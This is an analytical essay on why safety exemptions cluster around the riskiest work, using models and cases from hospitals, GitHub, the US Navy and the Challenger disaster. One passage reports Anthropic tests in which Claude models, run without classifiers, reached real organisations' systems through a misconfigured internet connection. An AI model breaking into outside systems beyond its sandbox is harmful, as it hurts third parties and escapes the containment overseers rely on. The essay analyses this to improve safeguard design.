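# Why safety exemptions cluster where risk is highest, and how to design against it

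## What safety exemptions are and how to tell whether they follow risk

A safety exemption is permission for a person, a system or a use to operate without a safety control that would otherwise apply. For example, a university lets a department keep an old computer that no longer gets security updates, a doctor reads a warning about a drug dose and prescribes it anyway, or an AI company gives a vetted security researcher a model with some of its filters turned down. Exemptions exist because no rule fits every case, and careful organisations plan for them. NASA's directive *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021), which covers how projects may ask for release from the agency's own rules, calls such requests "both an expected and accepted part of establishing proper requirements".

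How much damage exemptions do depends on where they fall. Exempting a tenth of an organisation's work removes little protection if that tenth is harmless, but most of it if that tenth holds nearly all the danger. The worry is that exemptions cluster, meaning that high-hazard activities are exempted at a higher rate than low-hazard ones. Hazard is the expected loss from an activity without the control. Residual risk is the expected loss that remains under the current controls and exemptions. Clustering can result from bad incentives, sound judgement about awkward cases, or the counting method, and a list of exemptions is not enough to tell which.

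### Controls, waivers and overrides

The broadest definition of a control in the *security control and privacy control* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology glossary is a "measure that is modifying risk", which covers policies and working habits as well as devices. The study of exemptions needs a narrower definition, in which a control is any measure that blocks, slows or reports a dangerous action. An exemption from a control is either a waiver, which someone with authority grants in advance, usually in writing, or an override, which the person interrupted by the control takes on the spot.

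GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, allows both overrides and waivers of a control called push protection, which stops anyone from uploading ("pushing") code that contains a secret such as a password. According to GitHub's *Delegated bypass for push protection*, an organisation can let chosen people push blocked code anyway, and each such push is an override. Everyone else has to file a request, which expires after seven days. If a reviewer approves it, the result is a waiver for that one upload. The organisation can also exempt certain accounts from the check entirely, which GitHub recommends for trusted automation such as migration bots. This waiver is far broader because it covers every future upload, whatever the code contains.

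University IT departments exempt whole machines in the same way. *Security Exceptions*, a staff guide from the University of California, Merced, defines an exception as permission to keep running a system that cannot comply with security policy. The applicant has to name compensating controls, which are substitute protections while the original control is off. Under NIST's *compensating security control* definition, the substitute should give "equivalent or comparable protection". In the campus's example, the department moves an outdated machine behind a firewall and installs software on it that detects intruders.

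In hospitals the typical control is the drug alert. Prescribing software checks each order against facts such as the patient's age, allergies and other medicines, and warns the doctor if something looks wrong. A doctor who completes the order unchanged has overridden the alert. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) covers a Seoul emergency department where the warning was a line of text in the order form. It did not interrupt the doctor, so overriding it took no effort. Other hospitals use pop-up windows that the doctor has to dismiss, sometimes by giving a reason.

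AI laboratories use several safeguards, including blocking classifiers, which are separate programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and stop prohibited content. Such a classifier is usually a hard stop, meaning that the person it interrupts cannot override it alone and needs a waiver to get past it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs a Cyber Verification Program that gives qualifying security professionals "reduced blocking classifiers" so that they can do work such as malware analysis. As a compensating control, Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data, which helps it watch for misuse. Organisations that are already exempt from data retention for certain models can keep that exemption for internal work, so one waiver can loosen the conditions of another.

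### Workarounds and accidental gaps

Waivers and overrides are formal exemptions because the organisation itself provides them. People also bypass controls informally. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) defines workarounds as "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions to normal procedures or workflow". Observers followed nurses on drug rounds in four Dutch hospitals, where a nurse should scan the patient's wristband and the medicine before giving a dose. The nurses knew that someone was watching them but not what the observer was recording. The observers saw at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 administrations (62.7%). The most common kind was procedural, such as not scanning at all. Skipping a scan triggers no alert and leaves no override in the log, so a hospital that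 relied on its scanner records would have missed most of these workarounds.

An accidental gap is one where nobody decided to go without the control. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an organisation whose software warned doctors when a patient was about to receive two anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. The software ignored duplicates given by different routes, which is sensible for a medicated shampoo and a tablet of the same drug. But this meant doctors got no warning when a patient taking one anticoagulant by mouth was due another by injection, though the combination was probably a mistake.

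A formal exemption and an accidental gap can occur in the same incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The formal exemption was Anthropic's decision to run the models without the classifiers and monitoring it uses on released products, because the tests are meant to measure what the underlying model can do. The models still had their safety training, unlike helpful-only models, which are trained to comply without the usual refusals. The accidental gap was a live internet connection on the test machines, caused by a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about. Anthropic wrote that running such tests without safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained. Isolation from the internet was in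 effect the compensating control, and the misconfiguration removed it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also covers a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, where testers had switched off the cyber safeguards and intentionally given the model internet access.

Whether a control is off by permission, habit or mistake makes no difference to the amount of risk, but it makes a large difference to measurement. A formal exemption normally leaves a record, a workaround can be detected only by observation, and nobody may know about an accidental gap. A register of waivers therefore understates how much work is done without controls, and the unrecorded cases may follow a different pattern. In the Dutch hospitals, the odds of a workaround were 28% higher for medicines that patients did not take by mouth, a group that includes injections.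 This is at most weak evidence that workarounds cluster where risk is highest, because van der Veen and colleagues did not score how dangerous each dose was.

### The arithmetic of clustering

The effect of clustering on total risk follows from a short calculation. Let r be the hazard of an activity. Let k be the share of that hazard that the control removes when it is on, so that k = 0.9 means that nine-tenths of the expected loss disappears. Let e be 1 for an exempt activity and 0 for any other. A covered activity then has residual risk (1 − k)·r, and an exempt one has the whole of r. One expression fits both: (1 − k)·r + k·e·r. To average this over all activities, use the rule that the mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance:

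mean residual risk = (1 − k)·mean(r) + k·[mean(e)·mean(r) + Cov(e, r)]

No control catches everything, so (1 − k)·mean(r) is the risk that would remain if nobody had an exemption. In the brackets, mean(e) is the exemption rate, so k·mean(e)·mean(r) is the protection lost if exemptions are unrelated to hazard. The remaining term, k·Cov(e, r), is how much risk rises or falls because of where the exemptions fall. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise together. It is zero if exempt activities are on average as hazardous as the rest, positive if they are more hazardous and negative if they are less. Since e is always 0 or 1, the covariance equals p·(1 − p) times the gap in mean hazard between exempt and covered activities, where p is the exemption rate.

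Suppose an organisation has 100 deployments, or systems in use. Ninety have a hazard of 1 each and ten have a hazard of 50 each, in any unit of expected loss. The total hazard is 90 + 500 = 590. The control removes 90% of a deployment's hazard when it is on.

| Exempt deployments | Exemption rate | Cov(e, r) | Total residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 59 |
| Ten with hazard 1 | 10% | −0.49 | 68 |
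| Ten at random (average) | 10% | 0 | about 112 |
| The ten with hazard 50 | 10% | 4.41 | 509 |

With no exemptions, the control leaves a tenth of the original hazard of 590, which is 59. Exempting ten deployments at random restores on average a tenth of the hazard the control had removed, or about 53, which brings the total to about 112. Exempting the ten riskiest leaves their full hazard of 500, plus 9 from the other ninety, for a total of 509. The exemption rate is 10% in both cases, but the remaining risk is about four and a half times as high when the riskiest deployments are exempt. The control then removes only 14% of the organisation's hazard, even though it removes 90% from each deployment it covers.

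A manager who watches only the exemption rate can even choose the riskier option. Each high-hazard exemption adds 45 to the total residual risk, as much as fifty low-hazard exemptions at 0.9 each. An organisation that exempted all ninety low-hazard deployments would have an exemption rate of 90% and a residual risk of 140, whereas exempting only two high-hazard deployments would give it a rate of 2% and a risk of 149.

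Chance can also produce clustering, at least when there are few exemptions. About a third of random draws of ten deployments include no high-hazard ones and leave a risk of 68. About a quarter include two or more, which already makes the exemption rate higher among high-hazard deployments than among low-hazard ones. A handful of waivers is therefore not enough evidence to infer a bias in approvals.

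The formula also assumes that the control is equally strong everywhere and that exempt activities have no protection. Compensating controls can change the result a great deal. If the ten riskiest deployments were exempt but a substitute removed 80% of their hazard, they would contribute 100 instead of 500, and the total would fall from 509 to 109. The hardest quantity to obtain is r, because few activities have a known expected loss. In practice, researchers use a proxy, such as how sick a patient is or how sensitive a machine's data are, so the accuracy of the result depends on how closely the proxy tracks r.

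### Four counting errors

Many controls act only where there is already a hazard, and this alone can make exemptions appear to cluster where risk is highest. In the 18 months that Yoo and colleagues examined, doctors in the Seoul emergency department entered 748,339 medication orders. The software issued 102,887 alerts, and the doctors overrode 65,616 of them (63.8%). They could override an alert only on an order that the software had flagged as risky, so a comparison of flagged and unflagged orders would show perfect clustering but reveal only how the alert works. Similarly, people need a waiver from an AI company's cybersecurity filters only for work that the filters might block. A useful comparison covers only cases in which the control acted or would have acted, and sorts them by how much was at stake.

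Raw counts also mislead, because they ignore how many cases were eligible. Triage nurses in the Seoul department graded each patient from level 1, the most severe, to level 5. The first four columns below come from counts that Yoo and colleagues published, and the last is overrides divided by visits.

| Severity level | Visits | Alerts | Overrides | Share of alerts overridden | Overrides per 100 visits |
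|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most severe) | 1,122 | 1,597 | 912 | 57.1% | 81 |
| 2 | 6,331 | 8,985 | 5,421 | 60.3% | 86 |
| 3 | 38,456 | 45,759 | 28,536 | 62.4% | 74 |
| 4 | 46,696 | 41,171 | 27,059 | 65.7% | 58 |
| 5 (least severe) | 8,581 | 5,375 | 3,688 | 68.6% | 43 |

Patients of middling severity had about thirty times as many overrides as the most severe group, but they also made thirty-four times as many visits. Per alert, overrides became steadily less common as patients got sicker, which is the reverse of clustering. The trend held after Yoo and colleagues adjusted for the type of doctor, complaint, alert and drug. Compared with level 3 (middling severity), the odds of an override were 18% lower at level 1 (most severe) and 23% higher at level 5 (least severe). Per visit, however, the sickest patients had nearly twice as many overrides as the least sick, because their treatment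 set off more than twice as many alerts.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The share of alerts measures clustering, because each alert is an occasion when the control applied and the doctor could set it aside. The rate per visit measures exposure, or how many disregarded warnings an average patient accumulates. A hospital should want both numbers, and either one is close to useless in a headline that doesn't name the denominator. Triage level is also a weak proxy for hazard because it grades how urgently the patient needs care. A very sick patient may get an alert about a minor hazard, while a mildly sick patient gets one about a serious hazard.

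A high override rate alone is poor evidence of harm. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse review 382 alerts from the same Seoul department against the patients' records. Doctors had overridden 355 of the alerts (92.9%), and the reviewers judged 340 of those overrides justified. Across all 382 alerts, they judged the doctors' response appropriate in 92.4% of cases, because only 28 alerts (7.3%) were relevant to the patient.

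The other 15 overrides were all among the 28 alerts that mattered, so doctors overrode more than half of the relevant warnings. That fits alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings after seeing many that did not matter. The overall override rate would not have shown that most overrides were right, or that the control was still failing where it was needed. However, Park and colleagues chose 20 alerts that doctors overrode often, expecting these to be the less relevant ones, and the reviewers' agreement on whether a response was appropriate was only fair (a kappa of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

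The measured override rate depends partly on how an override is defined. An earlier study at the hospital, based on computer logs, put the rate at 61.9%. The reviewers found that many doctors removed an order after an alert and then entered the same order again. Counting this as an override when it happened within 48 hours explains part of the rise to 92.9%. The choice of alerts and a change of drug database may explain some of the rest.

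Elsewhere, the share of appropriate overrides varies too much to assume. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found shares from 29.4% to 100%. All five of the studies that tracked harm from drugs reported more of it after inappropriate overrides. The share also depends on which cases reviewers pick. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care practices tied to two Harvard teaching hospitals, sampled 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. The researchers judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate, but that figure may not hold for clinicians who override less often.

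Incidents enter the statistics only if someone looks for them. Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July 2026, two days after its competitor OpenAI disclosed an incident. Among 141,006 test runs it found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. In August, while gathering files for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case as severe. A tally of known incidents for the first half of 2026 would have risen from zero in early July to three by the end of that month and four after August, only because Anthropic had examined more records.

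This error affects the evidence for clustering. Investigators naturally search exempt and dangerous work first, so they find incidents there and miss similar ones elsewhere, which makes exempt work look worse by comparison than it is. A search as wide as Anthropic's second one reduces this bias, but that search relied on automated screening, which had already missed a case.

The controls themselves can also fail without anyone noticing. In three of the cases that Wright and colleagues collected, alerts fired when they should not have, and the staff found out because annoyed users left comments. An alert that fails to fire doesn't prompt such comments. At one organisation, a reminder about help for smokers failed to appear for patients on a certain nasal spray, and the error was discovered because one of the researchers happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

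### Three explanations for the same pattern

An organisation may believe it has avoided these errors and still find its exemptions concentrated on its most dangerous work. One possible explanation is a selection effect, in which the process of requesting and approving exemptions favours high-hazard cases, for instance because the work that a control obstructs most is also under the most pressure to go ahead. Another is that the exemptions are justified. Anthropic's tests are a fair example, since nobody can measure what a model is capable of while a filter blocks its answers, and the dangerous capabilities are the ones most worth measuring. The pattern may also be an artefact of the counting. All three can produce the same positive covariance, so the formula can measure the size of the problem but cannot identify its cause.

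An artefact is the easiest explanation to rule out. The organisation needs to list every activity to which the control would apply, exempt or not, and search for incidents equally hard in both groups. If the clustering disappears, it was an artefact. Even a well-kept register of exemptions is not enough, because it contains only the activities for which e is 1. In the example above, it would hold ten entries with a hazard of 50, and a reader could not tell whether the organisation exempts its most dangerous work or whether all its work is that dangerous.

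To tell a harmful selection effect from justified exemptions, an organisation has to judge individual cases. Someone other than the applicant should score the hazard, before the request if possible, because applicants have an incentive to understate it. The organisation should also keep refused and withdrawn requests, so it can see whether exemptions cluster because teams on dangerous projects ask more often or because approvers grant their requests more readily. Expert reviewers who do not know the outcome should then judge a random sample of exemptions at each level of hazard. If the exemptions are justified, reviewers should approve of the high-hazard ones about as often as the others, and compensating controls should be in place and working. If there is a harmful selection effect, reviewers would approve of fewer exemptions as hazard rises, or requests with equal hazard and need would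 get different decisions depending on who asks. The security analyst Wendy Nather, in a column for Dark Reading, named senior management among the biggest sources of exceptions and recalled an executive who did exactly what he was most vocal about preventing.

Some organisations already ask for much of this. NASA requires each request to state the reasons, the resulting change in risk, the alternative actions for managing that risk, and whether and when the project will comply. Where human safety is at stake, the people who would bear the risk must formally agree to it. At UC Merced, the information security team assigns the risk rating, rather than the applicant. Neither procedure includes a list of comparable activities for which no one requested an exemption, and without one, even well-documented requests cannot show that exemptions cluster where risk is highest.

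The hospital studies have the opposite problem. Yoo and colleagues had data on every eligible alert and a rough proxy for hazard, but did not review whether each override was right. Park and colleagues did review the overrides, but only 13 of their 356 patients were in the most critical group, too few to tell whether judgement gets worse as the stakes rise.

An organisation with all this information could divide its residual risk between the explanations, since more than one can apply. In the earlier example, the ten riskiest deployments were all exempt and had a total risk of 509. If reviewers found that six of the ten exemptions were right and four were not, revoking the four would bring the total down to 329. That is still 270 more than the total of 59 without exemptions, but the extra risk would come from work that the organisation has reason to do. Refusing those six requests would stop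 the work, so the way to lower the risk would be better compensating controls.

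## Why pressure pushes exemptions towards the riskiest work

Exemptions can concentrate on dangerous work even if nobody acts in bad faith. People ask for an exemption from a control when they think its burden outweighs its benefit. On dangerous work the burden is often large and easy to see, while the benefit is hard to see because it is an accident that does not happen.

Pressure for exemptions starts when a control interrupts someone's work, which tends to happen more often where the risk is higher. A filter for hacking instructions seldom stops someone writing a letter but often stops someone testing a bank's defences. In the Seoul emergency department, the sickest patients set off more than twice as many drug alerts per visit as the least sick.

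The interrupted work also tends to be worth more and to have a deadline. Organisations accept the danger of a rocket launch or a naval deployment only because they expect a lot from it, so they lose more from a week's delay than they would on a minor project. People also notice the delay, because it appears on a schedule and someone has to explain it, whereas they don't see the accident that a control prevents. Suppose an exemption raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The organisation will still get through 99 years in 100 without one, and in each of those years the exemption will seem harmless.

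The person who approves an exemption is often responsible for the same deadline as the person who requests it. Renewal is easier to get than the first approval because the applicant can point to the earlier decision and the lack of accidents since, and because refusing would mean stopping work already under way.

### A model of who asks

A simple model can show which parts of this account matter most. The numbers are invented for illustration. As before, h is the hazard of an activity, and the control removes a share k = 0.9 of it. Complying with the control costs c = 0.3h in delay and lost work, so compliance costs more on dangerous activities. Asking for an exemption costs a flat f = 1, whatever the activity, because everyone fills in the same form. The decision-maker bears a share s of any harm, for example through injury, blame or a damaged career. That person asks for an exemption when

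c − f > s·k·h

The left side is what the exemption saves after the cost of asking. The right side is the decision-maker's share of the extra harm. Society gains only if that saving exceeds all of the extra harm (c − f > k·h).

| Hazard h | Saving, c − f | Harm borne if s = 0.2 | Harm borne if s = 0.4 | Extra harm to everyone, k·h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 14 | 9 | 18 | 45 |

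With s = 0.2, the team with a hazard of 50 asks for an exemption because it saves 14 and bears 9 of the harm. The team with a hazard of 1 doesn't ask, because filling in the form is more of a burden than complying. With s = 0.4, neither team asks. Either exemption would leave society worse off, the high-hazard one by 31. If every request succeeded, s = 0.2 would produce the worst row of the earlier example of 100 deployments, in which only the ten riskiest are exempt.

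Flat paperwork therefore screens out minor cases and leaves the dangerous ones. With s = 0.2, teams ask only if h > f/0.12, so only activities with a hazard above about 8.3 produce requests. Doubling the paperwork to f = 2 raises that threshold to about 16.7, so the organisation receives fewer requests, but with a higher average hazard. To deter the team with a hazard of 50, f would have to reach 6, and by then nobody with a smaller hazard would ask either. A manager who lengthens the form and sees the number of exemptions fall may have removed only the ones that hardly mattered. Abolishing the form is no better, because with f = 0 everyone asks, which removes the protection along with the clustering.

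In this model, an approver who faces the same deadline as the requester and bears the same share of the harm adds no protection. Such an approver will grant any exemption worth requesting, because they weigh the same benefit and harm but don't have to fill in the form.

People also act on the hazard they perceive, which may differ from the real one. When s = 0.4, the team with a hazard of 50 complies. If a run of uneventful months leads the team to believe that the hazard is only 25, it expects to bear 9 instead of 18. The compliance cost is still 15, because the real work is just as disruptive as before, so the team asks for an exemption.

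This result assumes that compliance costs more as hazard rises. If compliance cost 5 for every activity, the pattern would reverse at s = 0.2. The team with a hazard of 1 would ask for an exemption, since it would save 4 and bear 0.18 of harm, but the team with a hazard of 50 would not, since it would bear 9. Even with rising compliance costs, clustering would vanish if s were above one third, because nobody would gain by asking. The argument from pressure therefore applies only to organisations where controls are most expensive for the most dangerous work and the people who decide bear little of the harm.

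### Lapsed certifications in the US Navy

In 2017, US Navy ships in the Western Pacific had three collisions and ran aground once. Two of the collisions, involving the destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain, killed seventeen sailors. The investigations produced an unusually detailed record of exemptions.

The control was certification. A crew must periodically show proficiency in each of about 22 areas, from seamanship to air defence. If a certification lapsed and the ship was still needed, its captain could request a waiver supported by a Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan. The plan had to state why the certification had lapsed, what the risks were, which compensating controls would reduce them and when the crew would recertify. The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) noted that such cases "should be rare".

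They were not rare in Japan. Pendleton (2017) compared cruisers and destroyers by home port in *Navy Readiness*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| | Based in the United States | Based in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Planned time deployed | 19% | 67% |
| Planned time in training | 26% | 0% |
| Planned time in maintenance | 18% | 33% |
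| Expired certifications | "few exceptions" before deployment, according to Navy officials | 7% in January 2015, 37% in June 2017 |

US-based ships spend the remaining 36% of their schedule at home, ready to deploy. Japan-based ships counted as permanently deployed, so their crews trained at sea or in the gaps between missions. By June 2017, more than two-thirds of these ships' expired certifications had been out of date for at least five months. Pendleton told a House hearing that eight of the eleven ships had expired seamanship certifications.

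Much of the record fits the pressure explanation. Cruisers and destroyers in the region averaged 116 days at sea in 2015 and 162 in 2016. Requests for ships came from several sources, and the Navy's reviewers found that nobody ranked them properly, so "every task was a priority". A GAO analysis described in KJRH's *Concerns raised over safety of US Navy's Pacific Fleet* found that the operational schedule was the most common reason for a lapse. Late maintenance also used up time that crews could have spent training. The ships kept completing their missions until the accidents, and the reviewers wrote that this reinforced commanders' trust in their past decisions.

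The officers who approved waivers were under the same deadline as those who requested them. In testimony recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Navy Readiness* (2018), Admiral William Moran, then the Navy's second most senior officer, said that a captain's request went up through the local chain of command to the commander of the 7th Fleet, who made the final decision. That commander was also responsible for carrying out the missions. Rear Admiral Ronald Boxall told the same hearing that the approver was the surface force commander, whose job is to crew, train and equip ships. The two admirals gave different answers about who approved the waivers, so responsibility for the risk was probably unclear to others too.

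Renewal had become routine as well. Nearly every Japan-based ship had at least one expired certification, each covered by a plan. The waivers required compensating controls, but U.S. Navy reviewers found that the plans mostly reported missed training and a schedule for catching up, without a real assessment of the risk or useful steps to reduce it. The Navy cancelled all the plans in October 2017.

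The evidence that lapses clustered where risk was highest is weaker. Home port is a rough proxy for hazard. The Japan-based cruisers and destroyers were among the oldest ships in the fleet and worked in crowded waters, but US-based ships deploy to the same waters. One of the four ships in the 2017 accidents, the cruiser Lake Champlain, was not based in Japan. The figure for US-based ships is also an official description, not a count. The comparison supports the claim that busier ships had more exemptions, but testing for clustering would require lapse rates for missions of differing danger.

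It is also uncertain how much the lapses contributed to the collisions. All four ships had a valid navigation certification. Fitzgerald's seamanship certification had lapsed, but seamanship is not among the ten expired certifications that the Navy listed for Congress for John S. McCain. The reviewers found that the navigation test did not cover tracking and avoiding other ships, the skill that prevents collisions. In the model's terms, k was well below 0.9 for collisions, so a lapse removed less protection than it appeared to. The collisions are more strongly linked to lapses in surface warfare, a more advanced certification that required the bridge and the ship's combat information centre to work together. It had been expired for between nine and seventeen months on all four ships, and the reviewers thought that a current one might have compensated for weaknesses in the basic tests.

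### The waivers before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the cause to a seal in one of the two booster rockets. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and each joint between segments had two rubber O-rings to keep hot gas inside. The second ring was supposed to hold if the first failed.

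Tests showed that the joint could open under pressure and leave the second ring useless. In December 1982 the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA responsible for the boosters, stopped classing the joint as having a backup. This meant the joint no longer met a NASA rule that most shuttle systems must be able to survive one failure. NASA waived the rule for the joint in March 1983, about a week before the next launch. Two officials linked the waiver to the need to let that flight go ahead. Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied the link and said people in the programme regarded the boosters as one of their smallest worries.

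A second control came in July 1985. Engineers had taken apart the nozzle joint of a booster that flew in April and found that the first O-ring had never sealed. Hot gas had eaten away 0.171 inches of it, nearly twice the 0.090 inches that the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had calculated as the maximum. The second ring had held, but it was damaged too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint. Under Marshall's definition, the shuttle could not launch until the problem was solved or someone showed why it would not occur on the next flight.

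Mulloy then waived the constraint for every flight that followed, with six consecutive waivers before Challenger. The Rogers Commission found that neither Jesse Moore, the headquarters official who chaired the final readiness review, nor the manager of the whole shuttle programme knew about the constraint or any of the waivers, although NASA's rules required Marshall to report such constraints to the programme manager's level. Mulloy had imposed the constraint and could lift it alone, so it was never an absolute bar to launch. In his testimony he described it as a duty to present data on whether the latest damage was within past experience.

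According to the Commission's table, five of those six flights came back with heat damage or erosion in a booster seal. All of them landed safely, so each could serve as further evidence that the damage was tolerable.

Renewing a waiver for every flight is itself a burden, which gives people a reason to seek a permanent release. In December 1985, Marshall's engineering director wanted to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell, an engineer at Thiokol, sent in seventeen reasons for closing the O-ring problem, although the redesign was unfinished. When the Commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the closure but that staff had mistakenly recorded the problem as closed, so the constraint did not come up at Challenger's readiness review.

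This is strong evidence about approvers and renewals, but it cannot show that exemptions cluster where risk is highest without data on how often NASA waived constraints on less critical parts. The constraint also concerned the nozzle joint, but Challenger's failure was in a field joint, which connects two booster segments. Marshall's report on field-joint damage listed no constraint. Enforcing the nozzle constraint would still have kept Challenger on the ground, because it applied to every later flight. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, also pointed out to Mulloy that a calculation that had failed for one joint was suspect for the other.

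### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA and Thiokol came to accept the damage, and in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she called the process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers find that a part does not behave as its designers expected. They study the difference, decide it is tolerable and record it as an acceptable risk. When a slightly larger difference appears, they compare it with what they have already accepted rather than with the original design. Vaughan concluded that the managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, including those for waivers, and had not knowingly broken rules to keep to the schedule. In her view, pressure worked indirectly, by shaping what everyone took for granted.

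The O-ring record fits this description well. The designers expected no hot gas to reach the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found erosion of 0.053 inches. By 1984 Thiokol had calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and shown in a laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA accepted further flights on that margin of about 5%. In 1985 a ring lost 0.171 inches, which exceeded the limit, but the flights continued.

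In the request model, normalisation lowers the perceived hazard while the real hazard stays the same. It therefore matters most for dangerous work, where the gap between the two can grow largest. The Navy's reviewers described something similar in a passage quoted in Army Times' *Navy finds deep rooted failures led to fatal collisions* (2017), writing that the risks "accumulated over time and did so insidiously".

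One objection is that the idea presents a disagreement as a shared belief. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called the joint design unacceptable in 1977. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his management in writing that a failure of the field joint could kill a crew. His colleague Robert Ebeling told other members of the seal team that the company should stop shipping motors. These people had not come to see the damage as normal, but they lacked the authority to stop a launch. *The Challenger Launch Decision* can therefore seem too gentle on those who had that authority. The Commission was harsher, concluding that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre.

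Hindsight is a further difficulty, because every complex organisation accepts some departures from its original designs, and most of these never lead to a disaster. If investigators apply the label only after an accident, they can make it fit any accident, but it won't help anyone predict the next one. To use the idea in advance, people need a sign they can check, such as whether they are comparing new evidence with all of the old evidence.

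On the night before Challenger's launch, managers discussed whether cold weather made O-ring damage more likely. They looked only at flights with damage, and saw no pattern because the damage had occurred at both low and high temperatures. With the undamaged flights included, the record showed field joint damage on all 4 flights at 63°F (17°C) or colder, and on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or warmer. Somebody could have caught the error that evening. It is the same error as judging exemptions from a register that omits the work done without them.

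### Drift towards the safety boundary

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described work as having three limits. An organisation goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and an accident becomes likely if it crosses the third. Managers push work away from the financial limit by demanding efficiency, and staff push it away from the workload limit by finding easier methods. Both pushes move the organisation towards the accident limit, which people may discover only by crossing it, although they notice the other two daily.

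Rasmussen added that several layers of protection can make this worse. If one layer is missing, the others usually prevent an accident, so nobody sees an effect. Each department can then remove a little protection for sensible local reasons without knowing what the others have removed. This clearly happened in the Navy, where fleet headquarters cut training time because missions came first, repair yards ran late because their workload had grown faster than their capacity, and the training group in Japan was 30 to 40 people short. Expired certifications rose from 7% to 37% in about two and a half years, which is as close to a measurement of drift as such records provide.

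The main weakness of Rasmussen's model is that nobody can measure, before an accident, how far work is from the safety limit, so a critic can call almost any change drift. Organisations under similar pressure also move back from the limit, for example after a near miss or a strict inspection. Rasmussen allowed for this by including safety campaigns as a counter-pressure, but without measurements the model can't predict which way work will move.

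Drift also doesn't explain clustering by itself. If the pressure were equal everywhere, exemptions would multiply at the same rate in safe and dangerous work. Drift produces clustering only if the pressure is greater where the work is more dangerous, which is the assumption c = 0.3h in the model. The Navy and shuttle records make that assumption plausible, but neither includes the low-hazard work needed to test it.

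### When an exemption is the right decision

Exemptions could cluster around dangerous work even if approvers never made a mistake. Rules are written for ordinary cases, and dangerous work includes more unusual ones. Sometimes the danger is also the reason to act quickly.

Emergencies raise the cost of complying. Suppose that for the activity with a hazard of 50, a crisis raises the cost of delay from 15 to 60. The exemption now saves 59 after paperwork and adds 45 in expected harm, so society gains 14 from granting it. An expert may also be able to tell that a control gives little protection in a particular case. If the control would remove only a tenth of the hazard (k = 0.1), then even at the original delay cost of 15, the exemption saves 14 and adds only 5 in expected harm. In an example Boxall gave Congress, a crew might lack its seamanship certification only because it had no chance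 to practise mooring to a buoy. A commander gives up very little protection by sending that ship on a mission that involves no buoys. Similarly, most of the overridden drug alerts that experts reviewed in Seoul were not relevant to the patient.

Refusing an exemption can do harm that is as hard to see as the harm from granting one. A ship kept in port because a waiver was refused may fail to deter an attack, and no inquiry will list the refusal as a cause. An organisation that investigates only the exemptions that end badly will learn to grant too few.

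The Navy had a serious argument of this sort. A Japan-based ship was scheduled to be deployed for 16 months out of 24 and a US-based ship for 7 out of 36, so the Japan-based ship's share of time deployed was about 3.4 times as large. Giving the Japan-based ships the same 26% of their time for training would have taken up nearly two-fifths of their deployed time, if it all came out of deployments. North Korea was testing missiles during this period, and Fitzgerald was part of the American response. When the GAO warned about the practice in 2015, the Defense Department replied that the Navy knew the risks and had accepted them to keep more ships in the region. Moran also told Congress that an expired certification did not necessarily mean a crew was unqualified.

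This argument supports some of the waivers, but it cannot support nearly all of them. If the Navy treats every task as a priority, it can't use urgency to decide which missions justify an exemption and which could wait. The Navy's reviewers also found that headquarters sent ships out without fully understanding how ready they were, so the Navy accepted a risk it had not measured. Pendleton told the House hearing that the decision was, in retrospect, "a bad gamble".

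In the model, making the decision-maker bear more of the harm removes unjustified requests and keeps justified ones, which longer forms do not do. When s, the decision-maker's share of the harm, rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the ordinary request at hazard 50 disappears but the other two remain. In the emergency the decision-maker saves 59 and expects to bear 18, and where the control barely works the saving is 14 against a share of 2. NASA's move to independent approval after it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 follows similar reasoning. The share can also be too high. If people are blamed for accidents but get no credit for the work they make possible, s can in effect exceed 1. At s = 1.4, the decision-maker would expect to bear 63 in the emergency and would refuse an exemption that society needs.

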